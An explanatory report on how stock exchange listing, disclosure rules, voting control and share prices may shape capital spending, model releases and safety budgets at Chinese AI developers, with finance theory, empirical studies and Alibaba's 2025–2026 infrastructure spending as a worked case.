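# How stock market listing and shareholder pressure affect what Chinese AI companies release and spend

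## Which Chinese AI companies are listed, who controls them and what they must report

Five of China's main developers of large AI models are listed on a stock exchange: Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Zhipu and MiniMax. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and ByteDance are privately owned. Companies with similar products can have different kinds of owners. Zhipu and Moonshot, for example, are both young Beijing companies that build large language models (the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants) and let others download them. Since January 2026 Zhipu has had to publish accounts and answer to public shareholders, whose opinion of the company is reflected in its share price every trading day. Moonshot answers to its founder and to private investors, who cannot easily sell their stakes.

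It is unclear whether a stock market listing changes how much Chinese AI companies spend on computing, how often they launch models, whether they let others download those models, how hard they pursue revenue, and how much they spend on safety or hold back from release.

A *listed company* has shares that trade on a stock exchange and must publish regular accounts. A *private company* has shares that do not trade on an exchange, though the state may be among its owners. Most of the spending discussed here is *capital expenditure* (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets, mainly chips, servers and data centres. *Free cash flow* is cash from operations minus capex, using each company's own definition. An *open-weight release* makes a model's trained parameters public so that others can download and run it. *Safety spending* is the money, staff and computing that a company uses to test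 its models for harm and to reduce that harm. It excludes ordinary quality work and checking answers against state content rules.

A listed company that needs cash can make a *share placement*, a sale of new shares to selected investors, usually below the market price. The new shares cause *dilution*, a fall in the existing owners' percentage stake. Early investors often accept a *lock-up*, a period in which they agree not to sell. An *abnormal return* is the part of a share's price change that the market's move that day does not explain. If a share rises 5% while comparable shares rise 2%, its abnormal return is roughly 3%.

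### The companies in December 2026

| Company | Status | Exchange and first trading | Who holds control | Listing in preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Listed | New York, September 2014; Hong Kong, November 2019 | A partnership of senior managers, which nominates most directors | Already listed |
| Tencent | Listed | Hong Kong, June 2004 | No majority holder; one vote per share | Already listed |
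| Baidu | Listed | Nasdaq, August 2005; Hong Kong, March 2021 | Co-founder Robin Li, through shares with ten votes each | Already listed |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Listed | Hong Kong, 8 January 2026 | A founder-led group that votes together, without a majority | Shanghai; preparatory guidance complete |
| MiniMax | Listed | Hong Kong, 9 January 2026 | Founder Yan Junjie, through weighted votes | Shanghai; guidance under way in October |
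| DeepSeek | Private | None | Founder Liang Wenfeng | Shanghai, reportedly for 2027 |
| Moonshot AI | Private | None | Founder Yang Zhilin leads it; division of votes not public | Hong Kong, reportedly for early 2027; perhaps Shanghai too |
| ByteDance | Private | None | Co-founder Zhang Yiming, reportedly with most votes | None soon |

The listed companies are of two kinds. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu listed as internet companies long before large language models existed, and their share prices still depend heavily on shopping, games and advertising. Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) reports revenue of 3.3 billion yuan for the segment that holds its model laboratories and AI applications, about 1% of the group's 269 billion. Zhipu and MiniMax sell little besides models and services built on them. In June 2026 they were still the only listed mainstream independent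 model developers, according to TMTPost's *China's Top Two Large Model Firms Seeking Dual Listing in Hong Kong*.

Zhipu listed first. Caixin's *China's Zhipu AI Jumps in Hong Kong Debut* (2026) reports that the company began preparing for a Shanghai listing in April 2025 and turned to Hong Kong after the mainland regulator did not respond. Zhipu has since returned to its Shanghai plan, and both it and MiniMax now want to list on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies.

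A company applying to list in mainland China must first go through "guidance", in which a securities firm examines the company and trains its directors before the regulator's local office inspects the work. Zhipu reached that inspection in June 2026, according to Caixin's *智谱科创板IPO辅导验收 新模型刺激市值破9300亿港元* (2026). It had not completed its Shanghai listing by the end of November. Its monthly share return, *股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026), filed under its new name, Z.AI, lists only Hong Kong shares and unlisted shares.

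Companies start adjusting to public investors well before their shares trade, as MiniMax's pre-IPO guidance illustrates. According to 东方财富网's *MiniMax更新IPO辅导备案进展* (2026), CITIC Securities spent July to October on due diligence and classes. It also pressed MiniMax to set clear business goals and decide how to use the money it raised. CITIC found that the company had the necessary governance rules but could apply them better.

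This makes DeepSeek and Moonshot weaker examples of private companies. DeepSeek has also hired CITIC Securities, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026). It will reportedly have its accounts ready by the end of December 2026, apply around the turn of the year and list in 2027, according to DoNews' *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* (2026). It has already raised $15 billion from private investors, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026).

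On 31 December 2025 Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, told staff in an internal letter that private markets remained the more efficient source of money for AI start-ups, Caixin reported. By September 2026, however, the company had reportedly applied for a Hong Kong listing after dismantling its overseas holding structure, according to The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*. Ruberry (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing*, attributed its interest in also listing in Shanghai to a need for cash and a long queue of applicants in Hong Kong. Kitson (2026), in *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO*, gave the first quarter of 2027 as the target. Moonshot was therefore preparing to make its accounts public when it decided what to release and spend in late 2026.

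ByteDance, which owns TikTok and the Doubao chatbot, is the clearest remaining example of a private company. Its board concluded in early May 2026 that a listing was unlikely soon, according to a Nikkei Asia report relayed by 金融界 in *消息称字节跳动暂不考虑上市，估值有望破万亿美元* (2026). ByteDance must still either go public or let outside shareholders sell back their entire stakes by a set deadline, which it proposed in November to extend by four years, to 11 December 2030, as The Business Times reported in *TikTok owner ByteDance plans US$6 billion buyback at US$400 billion valuation* (2026).

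The same proposal shows how widely valuations of a private company can vary. ByteDance offered to buy back shares at a valuation of about $400 billion, while the June report had put its value in private trading above $600 billion. ByteDance's shares are not listed, so there is no exchange price to check either figure against.

### How often each exchange requires accounts

All five listed companies trade on Hong Kong's Main Board, which requires results twice a year. Under rules that HKEX, the exchange's operator, adopted in 2008, a company whose financial year follows the calendar must publish its first-half results within two months of the end of June. Once its directors approve the results, it must publish them at least half an hour before trading opens on the next business day. Full-year results are due within three months of the end of the financial year. HKEX also proposed making quarterly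 reports compulsory for Main Board companies, according to its *Consultation Conclusion*, but they remain a recommendation.

MiniMax keeps to the half-yearly cycle, which leaves long gaps in an industry where a model can be out of date within months. An investor who looked at the company in mid-October 2026 had accounts that ran to the end of June, and the rules allowed MiniMax until the end of March 2027 to publish the next set. MiniMax filled some of the gap in May with an operating update that gave user numbers and annualised revenue, TMTPost reported. Because the update was voluntary, MiniMax chose which figures to include and when to publish them.

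Mainland exchanges require four reports a year. The annual report is due within four months of the period's end, the half-year report within two months, and the reports on the first three and first nine months within one month.

Alibaba and Baidu also have shares in the United States, where they count as foreign private issuers, a category of non-American companies with lighter reporting duties. They must file an annual report, Form 20-F, within four months of year-end. They must also use Form 6-K to give American investors the material information they publish elsewhere. They do not have to file the quarterly Form 10-Q that the Securities and Exchange Commission requires of American companies, although the New York exchanges do expect half-year figures.

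No exchange, then, obliges Alibaba, Tencent or Baidu to report every quarter. All three do so by choice.

These rules are much stricter about when companies must report than about how much detail they must give on AI. Until mid-2026 Alibaba reported its model laboratories in a segment called "All others", along with businesses such as mapping and games. It then moved them into a new segment with its consumer AI app and its workplace agent. Only then could shareholders see that these businesses had together lost 13.9 billion yuan in the June quarter, up from 3.2 billion a year earlier, on the company's adjusted measure of operating profit. Alibaba still does not separately report this segment's spending on model training, app advertising or safety.

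Outsiders know less about ByteDance. In April 2026 the press reported that its 2025 net profit had fallen by more than 70%. Li Liang, a vice-president of its Douyin Group, replied that the figure reflected changes in the cost of preferred shares and options as well as new investment. Li said total revenue and profit had grown if the shares and options were excluded, 金融界 reported. Both versions may be accurate, but the public had no company accounts to check them against.

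### What a Shanghai listing would change for Zhipu and MiniMax

The clearest change from a STAR Market listing would be two more sets of accounts a year, for the first and third quarters. Investors in Hong Kong would get them too, because when a company releases information on another exchange, HKEX requires it to release the same information in Hong Kong at the same time. STAR Market rules also require a company that expects an annual loss to publish a forecast within a month of the year's end. Zhipu and MiniMax both lose money, so each would have to publish an estimate of its loss by the end of January, about two months before Hong Kong's deadline for full results.

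TMTPost expects this to make investors examine the two companies' profit prospects more often and more strictly. The forecast is reasonable but untested, since neither company had listed in Shanghai by the end of November.

A Shanghai listing may also require AI companies to disclose how much their models are used, as well as their finances. On 17 June 2026 the exchange published a guideline for AI model developers that apply under its fifth listing standard, a route for companies with strong technology and little income. *Shanghai clarifies IPO path for cash-hungry AI labs racing against US* (Shen, 2026) reported that the aim was to support "high-quality" companies that had not yet reached a certain scale of revenue. According to DoNews, applicants must have at least one model in large-scale use and a place in recognised model rankings, and must disclose their number of users, the volume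 of calls to their models, their download ranking in the main developer communities and the state of their commercial deployments.

DoNews considered the guideline a perfect fit for DeepSeek. Zhipu and MiniMax already have revenue and may be able to apply by another route, in which case they would not have to make these disclosures.

A Shanghai listing would also affect Zhipu's existing shares. According to its November return, 263.1 million shares trade in Hong Kong and 224.5 million, or 46% of the total, are unlisted. In such a listing, the unlisted shares normally become Shanghai shares, which their holders can sell once any lock-up ends. Zhipu would then have two groups of public investors and two share prices, which could differ.

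### News that cannot wait for the accounts

Between reports, a listed company must announce important news promptly. Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Ordinance requires companies to disclose inside information as soon as reasonably practicable. It defines inside information as specific information about a company that the investing public does not generally know and that would be likely to move the share price materially if it did. HKEX's *Chapter 13*, the part of the Main Board rules on continuing duties, also requires companies to correct a false market in their shares. If a company cannot make the announcement promptly, the exchange may halt trading. Mainland law and the New York exchanges impose similar duties.

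Model launches can fall within this definition. Caixin reported that Zhipu's shares rose 12.6% on the day it released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, so knowing about the model beforehand was plausibly worth money. Zhipu still doesn't have to announce every promising training run, because the ordinance exempts trade secrets and unfinished negotiations for as long as the company keeps them confidential. If they leak, the exemption ends and the company may have to disclose them earlier than it planned.

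DeepSeek, by contrast, can stay silent about an unfinished or failed model, at least until it lists.

### Who can dismiss the management

Shareholders learn what management is doing from accounts and announcements, but they need votes to change it. A shareholder who thinks a company spends too much on chips can, in principle, vote against its directors or sell the shares, but at several of these companies only selling is practical.

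The Alibaba Partnership, a body of senior managers, has the right to nominate a simple majority of Alibaba's board, even though the company has a single class of shares with one vote each. If shareholders reject a nominee, the partnership can appoint someone else until the next annual meeting. Removing the nomination right would require 95% of the votes cast. Hong Kong's rules therefore class Alibaba as a company with weighted voting rights, the general term for arrangements that give some people more say than their shares would. Six of its ten directors were independent in August 2026, which provides a check on the executives but does not let shareholders choose a different majority.

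Baidu reaches a similar result with two classes of shares. One class carries one vote per share and the other carries ten, and Robin Li holds most of the ten-vote shares.

MiniMax also has weighted votes, which is why its name on the Hong Kong exchange ends in "-W". The rules in force when it listed allowed up to ten votes per founder's share, and required the holders of such shares to own at least 10% of the company at listing. Founders with exactly 10% of the shares, at ten votes each, would have 100 votes for every 90 held by others, or about 53% of the total. Some decisions, including changes to the company's constitution and the appointment or removal of independent directors, are still made at one vote per share, but the choice of chief executive is not.

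Tencent and Zhipu have no such arrangement. Tencent's largest shareholder, the Dutch-listed investment company Prosus, holds a little over a fifth of the shares, and a simple majority of votes can remove a director. Zhipu's founders and their associates vote as a bloc but have less than half of the votes. Outside shareholders at either company could outvote management if they organised, though at Zhipu many of the votes belong to holders of unlisted shares.

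So a listing does not by itself let shareholders direct a company. In late May 2026, as MiniMax prepared its second listing, a reporter asked Yan Junjie when the company would make a profit. Yan answered that the core issue for the sector was still how to speed up development, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch*. Many investors in young AI companies also want growth before profit, so the answer may have satisfied them. Shareholders who disliked it had little chance of voting Yan out, but they could sell their shares.

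## How a share price can affect a company's decisions

When a MiniMax shareholder sells shares to another investor, the company's bank balance stays the same. A lower share price therefore changes management's decisions only if it affects something managers need or care about. It can make raising money more expensive, reduce the value of staff pay, put managers' jobs at risk or attract a takeover bid. Managers may also treat the price as information about their business.

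### Raising new money

When a company's share price is higher, it can raise the same sum by issuing fewer new shares, so its existing owners keep more of the company. Suppose a company with 500 million shares wants to raise HK$20 billion for chips. At HK$1,000 a share, it issues 20 million new shares and the existing owners keep 96% of the company. At HK$200, it issues 100 million and they keep 83%.

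The share price also determines how much value a project must produce for the existing owners to break even. Suppose the managers believe each share is worth HK$400, or HK$200 billion for the whole company. If they sell new shares at HK$200 to buy HK$20 billion of chips, the chips must produce HK$40 billion of value for the existing owners to break even. If they sell at HK$1,000, the project could lose HK$12 billion without leaving the existing owners worse off. The share price can therefore lead managers to fund a poor project when it is high or reject a good one when it is low.

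This matters little to a company that can pay for its chips from profits or borrowing. Polk and Sapienza, in *The Stock Market and Corporate Investment*, cite a 1990s estimate that companies on average got less than 2% of their finance from new outside shareholders. But the share price may still affect the decisions of a company that has enough cash today if it expects to sell shares later. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, argued that managers who know they will need shareholders' money try to keep short-term earnings up in the meantime, and that cash reserves protect them from this pressure.

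Private companies make the same calculation when they sell shares in a funding round, but they negotiate the price with a few investors at long intervals. A listed company has to sell near its market price, which changes every trading day.

### Paying and keeping staff

Many technology companies pay their engineers partly in shares. If an engineer receives 1,000 shares a year at HK$800 each, the grant is worth HK$800,000. If the price halves, the company must grant twice as many shares, add HK$400,000 in cash or accept a higher risk that the engineer will leave. Managers therefore have a reason to support the share price by bringing forward good news, such as a model launch, and putting off spending that investors dislike.

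A high share price can also lead a company to lose staff, because engineers who can sell their shares can afford to leave. *Innovator's Dilemma* (Bernstein, 2017) reports that Google warned of this in its 2004 prospectus. Many of its senior managers and key employees already had full rights to their first share options, so they might have had too little financial reason to stay.

The effect is weaker at companies that pay staff mostly in cash. It is also weaker while a lock-up or the terms of a share grant prevent staff from selling their shares.

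### Managers' pay and jobs

Managers who own shares have the most reason to care about the price just before they can sell. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen found that companies tended to cut spending on equipment, research and advertising when their managers' share awards were about to vest, or become fully theirs (cited in Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2014, *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*).

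A low share price can also threaten managers' jobs, because a bidder can buy control of the company cheaply and replace them. In a takeover, managers may also have to sell their own shares at a price they consider too low. An activist investor needs less money than a bidder because it buys a small stake and then campaigns for other shareholders' votes.

These threats depend on who holds the votes. Stein cites a survey of about 500 large American and Japanese companies, in which American executives ranked a rising share price second among nine goals and Japanese executives ranked it last. Abegglen and Stalk, who reported the survey, attributed the difference to Japanese practices that made hostile takeovers less likely, such as boards dominated by insiders. By the same reasoning, the managers of Alibaba, Baidu and MiniMax have little to fear from a bidder or an activist, while those of Tencent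 and Zhipu are more exposed. But even a founder with secure votes may watch the share price if the company needs to sell shares or keep its engineers.

### Learning from the price

A share price combines the opinions of many investors, some of whom know things that managers don't, such as what business customers plan to spend on AI. When Zhipu's shares jumped on the release of GLM-5.2, its managers could have concluded that demand would be strong and ordered more computing power. Unless they first worked out how much of the rise was an abnormal return, they could equally have dismissed it as general excitement about AI.

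Managers learn little from their company's share price when they already know more than investors, as they usually do about an unreleased model. Managers of an unlisted company can also learn from a listed company's share price, as DeepSeek's could from Zhipu's.

### When a good project lowers the share price

Suppose a project costs 100 now and returns 130 later. Leaving interest aside, it adds 30 to the company's long-run value. Investors see the 100 go out, give no credit for the later return and mark the company's market value down by 100. A manager who gives weight *a* to today's price and 1 − *a* to long-run value will invest only if

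(1 − *a*) × 30 > *a* × 100

This is true only when *a* is below 30/130, or about 0.23. A manager who puts a quarter of the weight on today's price therefore turns down a project that would have made long-term shareholders richer.

The threshold depends on how much investors expect the project to return. If they expect 65, they mark the company down by only 35, and the manager invests as long as *a* is below about 0.46. If they expect the full 130, the price rises and the conflict disappears. Short holding periods alone therefore do not make companies short-sighted. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* points out that even a trader who sells within days gains from a long-term investment, provided other investors recognise its value straight away.

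A manager's *a* can be low one year and high the next. It rises, for example, when the company is about to sell shares or when the manager's own shares are about to vest.

### Why managers cut investment even when investors are not fooled

Investors who learn from experience that managers cut research to improve results can discount the reported profit. The economist Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that managers cannot systematically fool the market, so those who want a high share price will look after the company's long-run value. Stein's model explains why managers may still cut good projects.

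In the model, a company's earnings have a lasting part, which drifts from year to year, and a temporary part, which is luck. Nobody can see the two parts separately, so investors use total earnings to forecast future earnings. Managers can add an amount *b*, which investors cannot observe, to this year's earnings by skipping investments that would have paid off later. Next year's earnings then fall by *c*(*b*), which rises ever faster as *b* grows because managers skip their weakest projects first and then better ones.

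Each year the managers sell a fraction π of their shares at the market price and keep the rest. Stein also interprets π as the chance of a takeover, or as the pressure on a company that will need to issue shares. Managers do best for themselves by increasing *b* until

*c*′(*b*) = [(1 + *r*) / (1 − π)] × [1 + πα/*r*]

Here *c*′(*b*) is the cost next year of one extra unit of profit today, *r* is the return shareholders require, and α is the weight investors give to this year's earnings when they forecast later ones. If π is zero, the right-hand side equals 1 + *r*, and managers accept every project that returns more than *r*. As π rises, they demand a higher return.

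If *r* is 10%, managers sell a tenth of their shares each year, and α is 0.5, managers reject projects that return less than about 83%. If α is 0.1 instead, the minimum return is about 34%. These inputs are invented, and Stein did not estimate the effect for real companies.

Investors in the model correctly work out how much managers have inflated earnings and subtract it, so managers gain nothing from it. But if a manager stopped, investors would still subtract the usual amount and undervalue the company. If investors trusted managers not to inflate earnings, each manager would gain by inflating them. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people would both be better off cooperating but each has a reason not to.

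The model implies that managers are least likely to cut spending that investors can easily see and value, such as a new factory. They have more reason to cut long-term spending that looks like an ordinary running cost. Stein's examples include customer service and low prices that win market share. At an AI company, chips and data centres resemble the factory, while safety testing and careful preparation of training data are harder for outsiders to tell apart from other costs. However, Asker and colleagues extended a related model and found that if investors don't know how much a company ought to spend, managers may underinvest even when investors can see all of the spending.

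Young companies should feel less of this pressure, because investors can learn little about their future from current earnings. Stein quotes a joke among analysts of technology start-ups that they don't worry about current earnings until they turn positive. Zhipu and MiniMax still lose money, so their investors probably care more about revenue growth and model quality than about this year's loss.

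A large company can fund its AI laboratory with cash from businesses such as shopping or games, which reduces the need to sell shares. But investors judge the whole company largely on current earnings, so managers may cut the laboratory's budget to protect the group's profit. Stein describes the same problem for a biotechnology unit inside a mature company.

Stein also gives the real case of Analog Devices, a semiconductor maker. In 1980 it formed a subsidiary to finance small technology companies, and those companies' losses did not appear in Analog's income statement until accounting standards changed in 1985. Analog's investment through the subsidiary fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986 and $6.1 million in 1987, while its in-house research budget kept growing. The timing fits the theory, though one company's experience cannot establish the cause.

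A rise in a company's share price when it announces a new project also does not show that its managers invest enough. If managers reject all but the best projects, investors have good reason to welcome any they announce. A fall in spending is equally ambiguous. Jensen saw shareholder pressure as a useful way to stop managers wasting money, so a company that spends less after listing may be dropping bad projects as well as good ones.

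### When investors reward spending

A share price can also lead managers to spend too much. Suppose a project costs 100 and returns only 80, but investors like to see large AI budgets and raise the company's market value by 50 when the project is announced. The manager gains *a* × 50 from the higher price and loses (1 − *a*) × 20 in long-run value. Any manager with *a* above about 0.29 will go ahead.

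Polk and Sapienza call this "catering". In their model, managers invest more than they should when shares are overpriced and less when shares are underpriced. The size of the error depends on how soon shareholders expect to sell and how long the mispricing lasts. If shares are overpriced by 50%, and shareholders sell at the same average rate as the mispricing fades, managers will accept projects that return as little as 80 for every 100 spent. If shares are underpriced by 50%, managers will demand a return of at least 133.

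To test this, Polk and Sapienza used American company data from 1963 to 2000. They could not observe mispricing directly, so they looked for companies whose reported earnings were unusually high compared with their cash flow. Earlier research had found that such companies' shares tended to do badly afterwards. When earnings relative to cash flow were one standard deviation higher, investment was higher by about 7% of its average level. The relationship also held among companies that sold no new shares, which suggests that cheap money from share sales was not the only cause. It was roughly twice as strong at companies that spent heavily on research, whose projects outsiders find hard to value.

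Polk and Sapienza accept that their evidence cannot be conclusive, because a measure of mispricing may also reflect differences in risk. Still, their results are a reason not to assume that shareholders always want AI companies to spend less.

Investors can also change what they reward. Aghion and Stein (2008) analyse companies that must choose between sales growth and profit margins while investors shift their attention from one to the other. An AI company might cut its prices to win users while investors are focused on growth, then raise them when investors shift their focus to profit.

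### What studies of listed and private companies found

Asker and colleagues compared listed and private American companies between 2001 and 2011. They matched each listed company with the private company closest to it in size in the same industry, which gave them 2,595 listed and 1,476 private companies. The private companies added fixed assets worth 6.8% of their total assets each year, while the listed ones added 3.7%. Private companies' investment also responded about four times as strongly to investment opportunities, which the researchers measured by sales growth.

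If share price pressure explains why listed and private companies respond differently to opportunities, the difference should be largest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news. Asker and colleagues found this pattern, and they found no difference in industries where share prices did not react to earnings news.

These results may not apply to Alibaba or Tencent. Most of the listed companies in the matched sample were small, and the largest tenth of all listed companies responded to opportunities more strongly than the private companies did. The larger private companies in the United States are also a poor match for start-ups that depend on outside investors, because most of them have fewer than ten shareholders and an owner who runs the business.

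American tax returns suggest the opposite. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Public and Private Firms Invest Differently?* (2018), Kawano, Patel and Rao reported that the share of investment going to research and development was 11 percentage points higher at listed companies than at comparable private ones. That share rose by an average of 17 points after companies listed, and it fell sharply when companies left the stock exchange. The researchers caution that listing may not be the cause, because a company that plans to expand its research may list to pay for it.

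Both results could be right, because Asker and colleagues mainly measured spending on buildings and equipment and had no data on research spending, while the tax returns cover research as well. An AI company's chips count as equipment and its researchers' pay counts as research spending, so a listing could affect the two differently.

A listing may also help companies make large investments quickly. In *Do Private Firms Invest Differently than Public Firms?*, Gilje and Taillard found that listed American natural gas producers increased investment by about 80% in response to shale discoveries. The average listed producer raised outside capital worth 15% of its total assets in years of high gas prices, compared with 6% in years of low prices. As with shale gas, companies must spend a great deal on AI computing before they earn anything from it.

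Bernstein studied how listing affects innovation, using data on nearly 2,000 American technology companies that had applied to list. He compared those that went ahead with those that withdrew and stayed private. Companies often withdrew because the Nasdaq index fell soon after they applied, which had little to do with the quality of their research, so the comparison was closer to a random experiment.

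Bernstein found that the average quality of companies' patents, measured by how often later patents cited them, fell by about 40% in the five years after listing, compared with companies that stayed private. Inventors were 18% more likely to leave the newly listed companies, and the quality of patents by those who stayed fell by 48%. The listed companies also bought more technology from outside, and about 30% of their patents in those five years came from acquisitions.

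Andrews (2013) reported in an article for Stanford's business school that the decline was larger at companies where the chief executive did not also chair the board. Such chief executives usually have less protection from investors, which supports the idea that market pressure contributed to the decline. The finding could also mean that founders such as Robin Li and Yan Junjie are better placed to protect ambitious research.

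Patents are an imperfect guide to what AI companies release, because a company can release an important model without patenting it. *Going Public (2015)* makes a prediction more relevant to launches, that companies will produce more innovations after listing but take fewer risks with them. An AI company that followed this pattern would release frequent small updates and attempt fewer new designs. In a later review, *The Effects of Public and Private Equity Markets on Firm Behavior*, Bernstein (2022) concluded that listed companies benefit from cheaper capital and focus more on commercial products, while private companies are better suited to risky long-term work but pay more for capital.

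### More frequent accounts and delayed listings

*Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2017) compares US companies that had to start reporting more often with companies whose reporting schedules stayed the same. It covers 1950 to 1970, when regulators and stock exchanges gradually required more frequent reports. A Shanghai listing would also require Zhipu and MiniMax to report more often.

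The companies that reported more often cut their yearly investment in fixed assets by 1.5% to 1.9% of total assets. Their investment had averaged about 9% of assets, according to the finance magazine CFO, so this was a cut of roughly a fifth. Productivity and sales growth also fell. Kraft and colleagues considered whether the companies had merely stopped wasting money, but that should have raised productivity. The cuts were concentrated in industries where investments take longer to pay off.

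By contrast, *Consequences of More Frequent Reporting* (Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal, 2019) found virtually no effect on investment when the United Kingdom introduced quarterly reporting in 2007 or when it ended the requirement in 2014. But British companies could satisfy the rules with a written description of their business, and by 2010 only 8% of those in the sample gave quarterly figures for both sales and earnings. Shanghai requires quarterly accounts, so the American study is the closer comparison in this respect, although it describes a stock market of more than half a century ago.

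Lin William Cong and Sabrina Howell studied how waiting to list affects companies by examining two periods when the Chinese government suspended new listings, from September 2008 to July 2009 and from October 2012 to January 2014. Their sample contained 350 companies that regulators had already approved. Those that listed before a suspension began waited an average of three months, while the others waited an average of 16 months.

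One year after approval, companies whose listings were delayed had applied for 28% fewer Chinese patents than the others, according to *Government Interventions in Initial Public Offerings and Firm Innovation in China*, a summary from Stanford University's SCCEI. In the fourth year they still applied for 18% fewer, even though they had listed by then.

This seems to contradict Bernstein, who found that companies did better when they stayed private, possibly because the companies he studied had called off their listings, while the Chinese companies were waiting for a decision they could not predict. Cong and Howell concluded that uncertainty did more harm than a shortage of money. They based this partly on the fact that state-owned companies, which can borrow more easily, suffered just as much. Their study is therefore better evidence about the harm from an unpredictable delay than about the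 effect of having public shareholders.

### How to tell whether listing made a difference

To measure the effect of a listing, a researcher would compare the same company before and after it listed, then subtract the change at similar private companies over the same months:

effect of listing = change at the newly listed company − change at the private companies

Suppose a company launched four models in the year before it listed and seven in the year after, while its private rivals went from four to six. Launches rose by three at the listed company and by two at its rivals, so listing might explain one extra launch. Subtracting the rivals' increase removes the effect of anything that influenced all the companies equally, such as cheaper chips or a breakthrough that everyone copied. The estimate is right only if, without the listing, launches would have risen by the same number at the company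 and its rivals.

Among the main Chinese developers, only Zhipu and MiniMax can be compared before and after listing, because Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu listed long before they built large language models. Zhipu and MiniMax began trading one day apart, which makes it hard to separate the effect of listing from anything else that affected young model companies in early 2026.

The comparison also covers only five companies. Suppose Zhipu and MiniMax each increased their launches by more than any of DeepSeek, Moonshot and ByteDance did. There are ten ways to choose two companies from five, so if listing had no effect, these two would still have the largest increases by chance one time in ten. Researchers usually want that chance to be at most one in twenty.

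A company's behaviour can also start to change before it lists. In Bernstein's data, the quality of patents began to fall two years before companies listed, so anyone who simply compared patents before and after listing would have attributed an existing decline to the listing. MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek have also been preparing for new shareholders well in advance. Private companies may also react to the share prices of their listed rivals. If so, subtracting changes at private companies from changes at listed ones would hide part of the effect.

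Companies usually raise money when they list, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of the money from the effect of public shareholders. To avoid this problem, Asker and colleagues studied companies that listed without raising new capital, and found that they invested more in the five years before listing than afterwards. Zhipu and MiniMax both raised money when they listed, but DeepSeek provides a partial check because it raised outside money while still private. If all three spend more after raising money, the money is a more likely explanation than the listing.

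With so few companies, changes that only one explanation would predict are also useful evidence. If share prices matter because companies need new money, spending should follow the share price more closely at Zhipu and MiniMax than at Tencent, which can pay for much more from profits. If reporting dates matter, companies should cut long-term spending after they begin to report more often. A Shanghai listing could test this at Zhipu or MiniMax, because it would add extra reports when the company had already had public shareholders for some time.

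## Alibaba's capital spending plan and how investors responded

On 24 February 2025 Alibaba promised to invest at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in cloud computing and AI infrastructure over three years. Over the next year and a half its free cash flow turned negative, and in one quarter its adjusted profit fell to almost zero. In August 2026 it sold HK$80 billion of new shares to pay for more computing. In November its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the long-term plan might shrink. Alibaba's shareholders cannot easily replace its managers, so any influence they had on these decisions probably came through the share price.

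### What Alibaba promised

Alibaba made the promise in a voluntary announcement to the Hong Kong exchange. It gave the period as "over the next three years" without naming financial years, so the plan runs from February 2025 to February 2028. Counting by Alibaba's financial years, which begin in April, would move the end by only a month. The announcement contains no yearly amounts and no split between chips, servers and buildings.

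In a press release the same day, Alibaba (2025) added that the sum exceeded its total spending on AI and cloud computing over the previous decade. In April 2020 the company had pledged 200 billion yuan for cloud infrastructure over three years, about half of its revenue in the 2019 financial year, according to *Alibaba will invest $28 billion in the cloud* (Huang, 2020). The 2025 pledge was nearly twice as large in yuan but smaller relative to revenue, at about 37% of Alibaba's revenue in the year to March 2026.

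### What Alibaba has spent

In the June quarter of 2025, the first full quarter after the promise, Alibaba's capex was 38.7 billion yuan and its free cash flow was minus 18.8 billion. The table covers the next five quarters, in billions of yuan. Adjusted net profit leaves out share-based pay, gains and losses on investments and some other items. Cloud growth is the change in cloud revenue from the same quarter a year earlier. From June 2026, the cloud figures include Alibaba's chip designer, T-Head.

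| Quarter (month of results) | Capex | Free cash flow | Adjusted net profit | Cloud growth | What management promised | Share move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 (November) | 31.5 | −21.8 | 10.4 | 34% | To reinvest profits and free cash flow; capex might exceed the pledge | Up before the US market opened |
| December 2025 (March) | about 24.7 | +11.3 | 16.7 | 36% | To increase investment | – |
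| March 2026 (May) | about 26.7 | −17.3 | 0.1 | 38% | To keep investing in AI and cloud | Up |
| June 2026 (August) | 67.7 | −44.7 | 20.7 | 45% | "Disciplined and sustained" investment | Down as much as 10.5% on the share placement, four days after the results |
| September 2026 (November) | 50.5 | −34.5 | 19.9 | 53% | Positive cash flow in the second half of 2028; long-term plans might shrink | Up more than 4% before the US market opened, then down |

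The capex figures for the December and March quarters are estimates, calculated by subtracting free cash flow from operating cash flow. In the other four quarters since April 2025, this method comes within about 2% of Alibaba's reported capex.

The share moves are rough evidence. They include the wider market's movement that day, so they are not abnormal returns. Some, such as the November 2025 rise reported in RTTNews' *Alibaba Q2 Profit Down*, cover only trading before the US market opens, when few people trade.

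Alibaba was ahead of schedule at the end of September 2026. Its capex over the six quarters from April 2025 was about 240 billion yuan, or 63% of the promised minimum of 380 billion, when 53% of the three years had passed. Including the March quarter of 2025, which had five weeks left after the promise, would add at most 24 billion. To reach 380 billion by February 2028, Alibaba needed to spend only about 25 billion a quarter, half of what it spent in the September quarter of 2026. At the September quarter's pace, it would pass 380 billion by the end of June 2027.

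Alibaba spent well over 90% of its recent capex on AI and cloud infrastructure, and the rest on other things, such as warehouses. In Alibaba's *Announcement of the September Quarter 2025 Results*, the finance chief, Toby Xu, put AI and cloud capex over the previous four quarters at about 120 billion yuan. The group's total capex in those quarters was about 127 billion yuan by the subtraction method.

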